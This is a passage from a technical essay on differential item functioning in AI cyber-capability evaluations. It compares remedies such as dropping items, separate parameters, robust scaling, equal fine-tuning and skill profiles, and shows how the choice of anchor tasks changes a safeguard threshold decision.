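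With one run per task, random variation could easily hide this difference, and more runs would not remove the difference. The effect also depends on ability. The same DIF adds only 1.4 points for models whose ability is two logits above the tasks' difficulty.

If two of the four tasks are instead one logit harder for family B, the shifts cancel and both models have an expected score of 50%. The shifts don't cancel exactly at other levels of ability. If both models are two logits more able, family B's expected score is 0.8 percentage points lower than family A's.

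Changes to the scoring can also undo this balance. If the two tasks that favour family B count double, family B gains 2.1 points. If a screen for DIF removes only those two tasks, family B falls 2.6 points behind on the remaining 18. Removing only some of the tasks with DIF can therefore make a balanced test unfair, which is a serious risk when a panel of models is too small to reveal most of the DIF.

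### Remedies and what they can hide

In a hypothetical suite of 16 short tasks and four long exploits, both families' models complete an average of 50% of the short tasks, but family B's models average 80% on the long exploits and family A's average 40%. Overall, family B scores 56% and family A scores 48%. Relative to the short tasks, the long exploits are 1.8 logits easier for family B than for family A.

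*The trade-off between model fit, invariance, and validity*, a study of science tests in PISA, the international survey of school students, lists three ways to treat an item with DIF: keep it, delete it, or split it into a separate item for each group. Each choice trades off how well the statistical model fits against whether the item's parameters are the same for every group.

#### Dropping or down-weighting items

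Without the four exploits, both families score 50%. This comparison is fair if the gap came from leaked solutions, but if it came from better long-run tool use, the assessor has removed the part of the hazard on which the families differ. Cichrová and colleagues say it may be reasonable to keep an item whose second trait is part of what the test should measure, but essential to remove the item if the trait is not.

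Weights can limit the side effects of dropping items. Zheng and Yang's weights kept the balance of topics, but within each topic the score still depended only on the tasks on which the families differed least. It is also unclear how many items to keep. The reversals among nearly tied models were substantial whether Zheng and Yang kept 30%, 50% or 70% of the items. Suspect items can instead be kept at a lower weight, which reduces both the bias they might introduce and the evidence of hazard they might provide.

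#### Separate parameters for each family

Splitting keeps every task but lets the suspect ones have different difficulties in the two families. Only the remaining anchors then determine how the families compare.

*Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) tested this approach on simulated answers to eight survey questions, four with DIF and four without. With the four DIF-free questions as anchors, the approach recovered the true difference between the groups most accurately in nearly all conditions. A model that treated all eight questions as invariant did well only when the answers were precise enough and had enough response categories. But the simulation used anchors already known to be free of DIF, which an assessor would have to find.

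In the example, splitting the exploits makes the families look equally able, just as deleting them does. Family B's 80% success rate shows up in the analyst's estimates as easier tasks instead of greater skill. The split tasks still help rank models within each family if there are enough models to estimate the extra difficulties. With three or more developers, different pairs may be linked through different tasks, so a gap between A and B may not mean the same thing as a gap between A and C.

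#### Robust scaling

Robust scaling treats the largest cluster of items as invariant. With precise estimates, it would give the four exploits little or no weight, and the families would again appear equal. The assessor gets no warning that these were the most dangerous tasks, because the calculation uses only their difficulties.

The same estimator can help separate a grader's effect from a task's. causalfragility-lab's software package *aiDIF* compares an item's DIF under human and AI scoring of people's answers to check whether AI scoring changes the item's difficulty differently across groups. An assessor could adapt this to exploit reports graded by a language model. If a task were 1.2 logits easier for family B with human graders and 1.9 logits easier with the AI grader, the AI grader would account for 0.7 of the 1.9 logits.

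This comparison uses four calibrations, one for each combination of family and grader, and each has its own arbitrary zero. The package can align them under the assumption that changing the grader affects the families differently on only a minority of items. It would therefore not detect an AI grader that favoured family B's writing on every report.

#### Equal preparation

Sühr and colleagues point out that AI researchers can control a model's preparation directly, by holding the training data constant or by fine-tuning every model on the test task. Holding the training data constant is impractical for finished models from rival developers, but fine-tuning is possible where developers grant access. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the same task data, most of the newer models' lead disappeared.

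The method assumes that extra practice makes up for differences in preparation without teaching some models much more than others. If family B's lead on the long exploits disappears after both families practise on similar tasks, family A probably lacked practice more than deeper ability.

However, equal preparation changes what the comparison measures. An attacker who can fine-tune both models may find them equally useful, but one who can only use the released versions gets an 80% success rate from one and 40% from the other. The assessor should therefore report results before and after the extra training. Training on exploits may also produce a more dangerous model, which the assessor would have to keep secure.

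#### A profile instead of one score

A profile would show that both families succeed on 50% of short tasks, while one succeeds on 80% of long exploits and the other on 40%. It can also keep readers from being misled by an average. Suppose an attack has three steps, and one model completes them 90%, 90% and 20% of the time, while another completes each step 60% of the time. The first model has the higher average, 67% against 60%. But if the steps are independent, it completes the whole attack 16% of the time, and the second model does so 22% of the time.

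Profiles depend on the assessor knowing which tasks require which skills. Jo and Wilson warn that skill-based theories need strong prior assumptions about this, and in their experiment, adding one skill changed the estimate of another. Each part of a profile is also based on fewer tasks. With one run per task and a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 11 percentage points for a score on 20 tasks but 25 for a score on four.

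A profile still requires invariance. If developer B's training data contained solutions to the long exploits, the profile would show where family B leads but not why. An assessor who must decide whether to restrict a model also needs a rule for combining the scores, and that rule can bring back the problems of a single score.

### Recomputing a threshold decision

Every remedy depends on assumptions, so an assessor can check whether the decision stays the same under different ones. *Mental Health Disparities Mediating Increased Risky Sexual Behavior in Sexual Minorities*, a study of twins, reports similar advice from Putnick and Bornstein, who recommend fitting one model that treats all items as invariant and another that relaxes this for the suspect items, then comparing the conclusions.

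Suppose each of 20 cyber tasks has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1 for family A. Extra safeguards apply to any model with an ability above 0.62, the level at which a model from family A would solve 65% of the suite. A new model from family B attempts each task 20 times and succeeds in 85% of attempts on the eight published short tasks, 55% on the six unpublished short tasks and 65% on the six unpublished long tasks.

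For each anchor set, the assessor assumes that the anchors are equally hard for both families and lets the other tasks have any difficulty for family B. With only one model from that family, the other tasks provide no information about the model's ability, so the estimate comes from the anchors alone.

| Anchor set | Tasks | Success rate | Estimated ability (95% interval) | Compared with the threshold of 0.62 |
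|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 20 | 70% | 0.85 (0.63 to 1.06) | Above |
| Short tasks | 14 | 72% | 0.95 (0.69 to 1.21) | Above |
| Unpublished tasks | 12 | 60% | 0.41 (0.15 to 0.66) | Estimate below, interval includes it |
| Unpublished short tasks | 6 | 55% | 0.20 (−0.16 to 0.56) | Below |

The decision depends on which tasks are used as anchors. The model is above the threshold if the published tasks are equally hard for both families. If they are easier for family B, perhaps because its developer trained on the solutions, the estimate is below the threshold. The assessor should report this dependence along with the four estimates, instead of choosing one row and presenting its interval as the full uncertainty, because the intervals reflect only random variation between attempts on these tasks.

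The table also shows that the next evidence to collect is results on new tasks with the same demands as the published ones. These would help show whether exposure explains the 85%, while more attempts on the existing tasks would only narrow the intervals.

Until then, the decision depends on how harmful each mistake would be. If leaving a dangerous model without adequate safeguards is much worse than adding unnecessary ones, the assessor could require safeguards whenever any reasonable anchor set puts the model above the threshold. The assessor should fix the anchor sets and the rule before seeing the results. Otherwise, a developer or critic could search for an anchor set that gives the result they want.

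A threshold can also refer to a specific attack, such as completing a particular simulated intrusion at least once in 20 attempts. This rule doesn't depend on anchors, because success on the task itself triggers the safeguards. To apply it fairly, the assessor has to give every developer's model the same network, tools and token budget. The rule would still miss a model that fails this intrusion but can carry out others that nobody tested.
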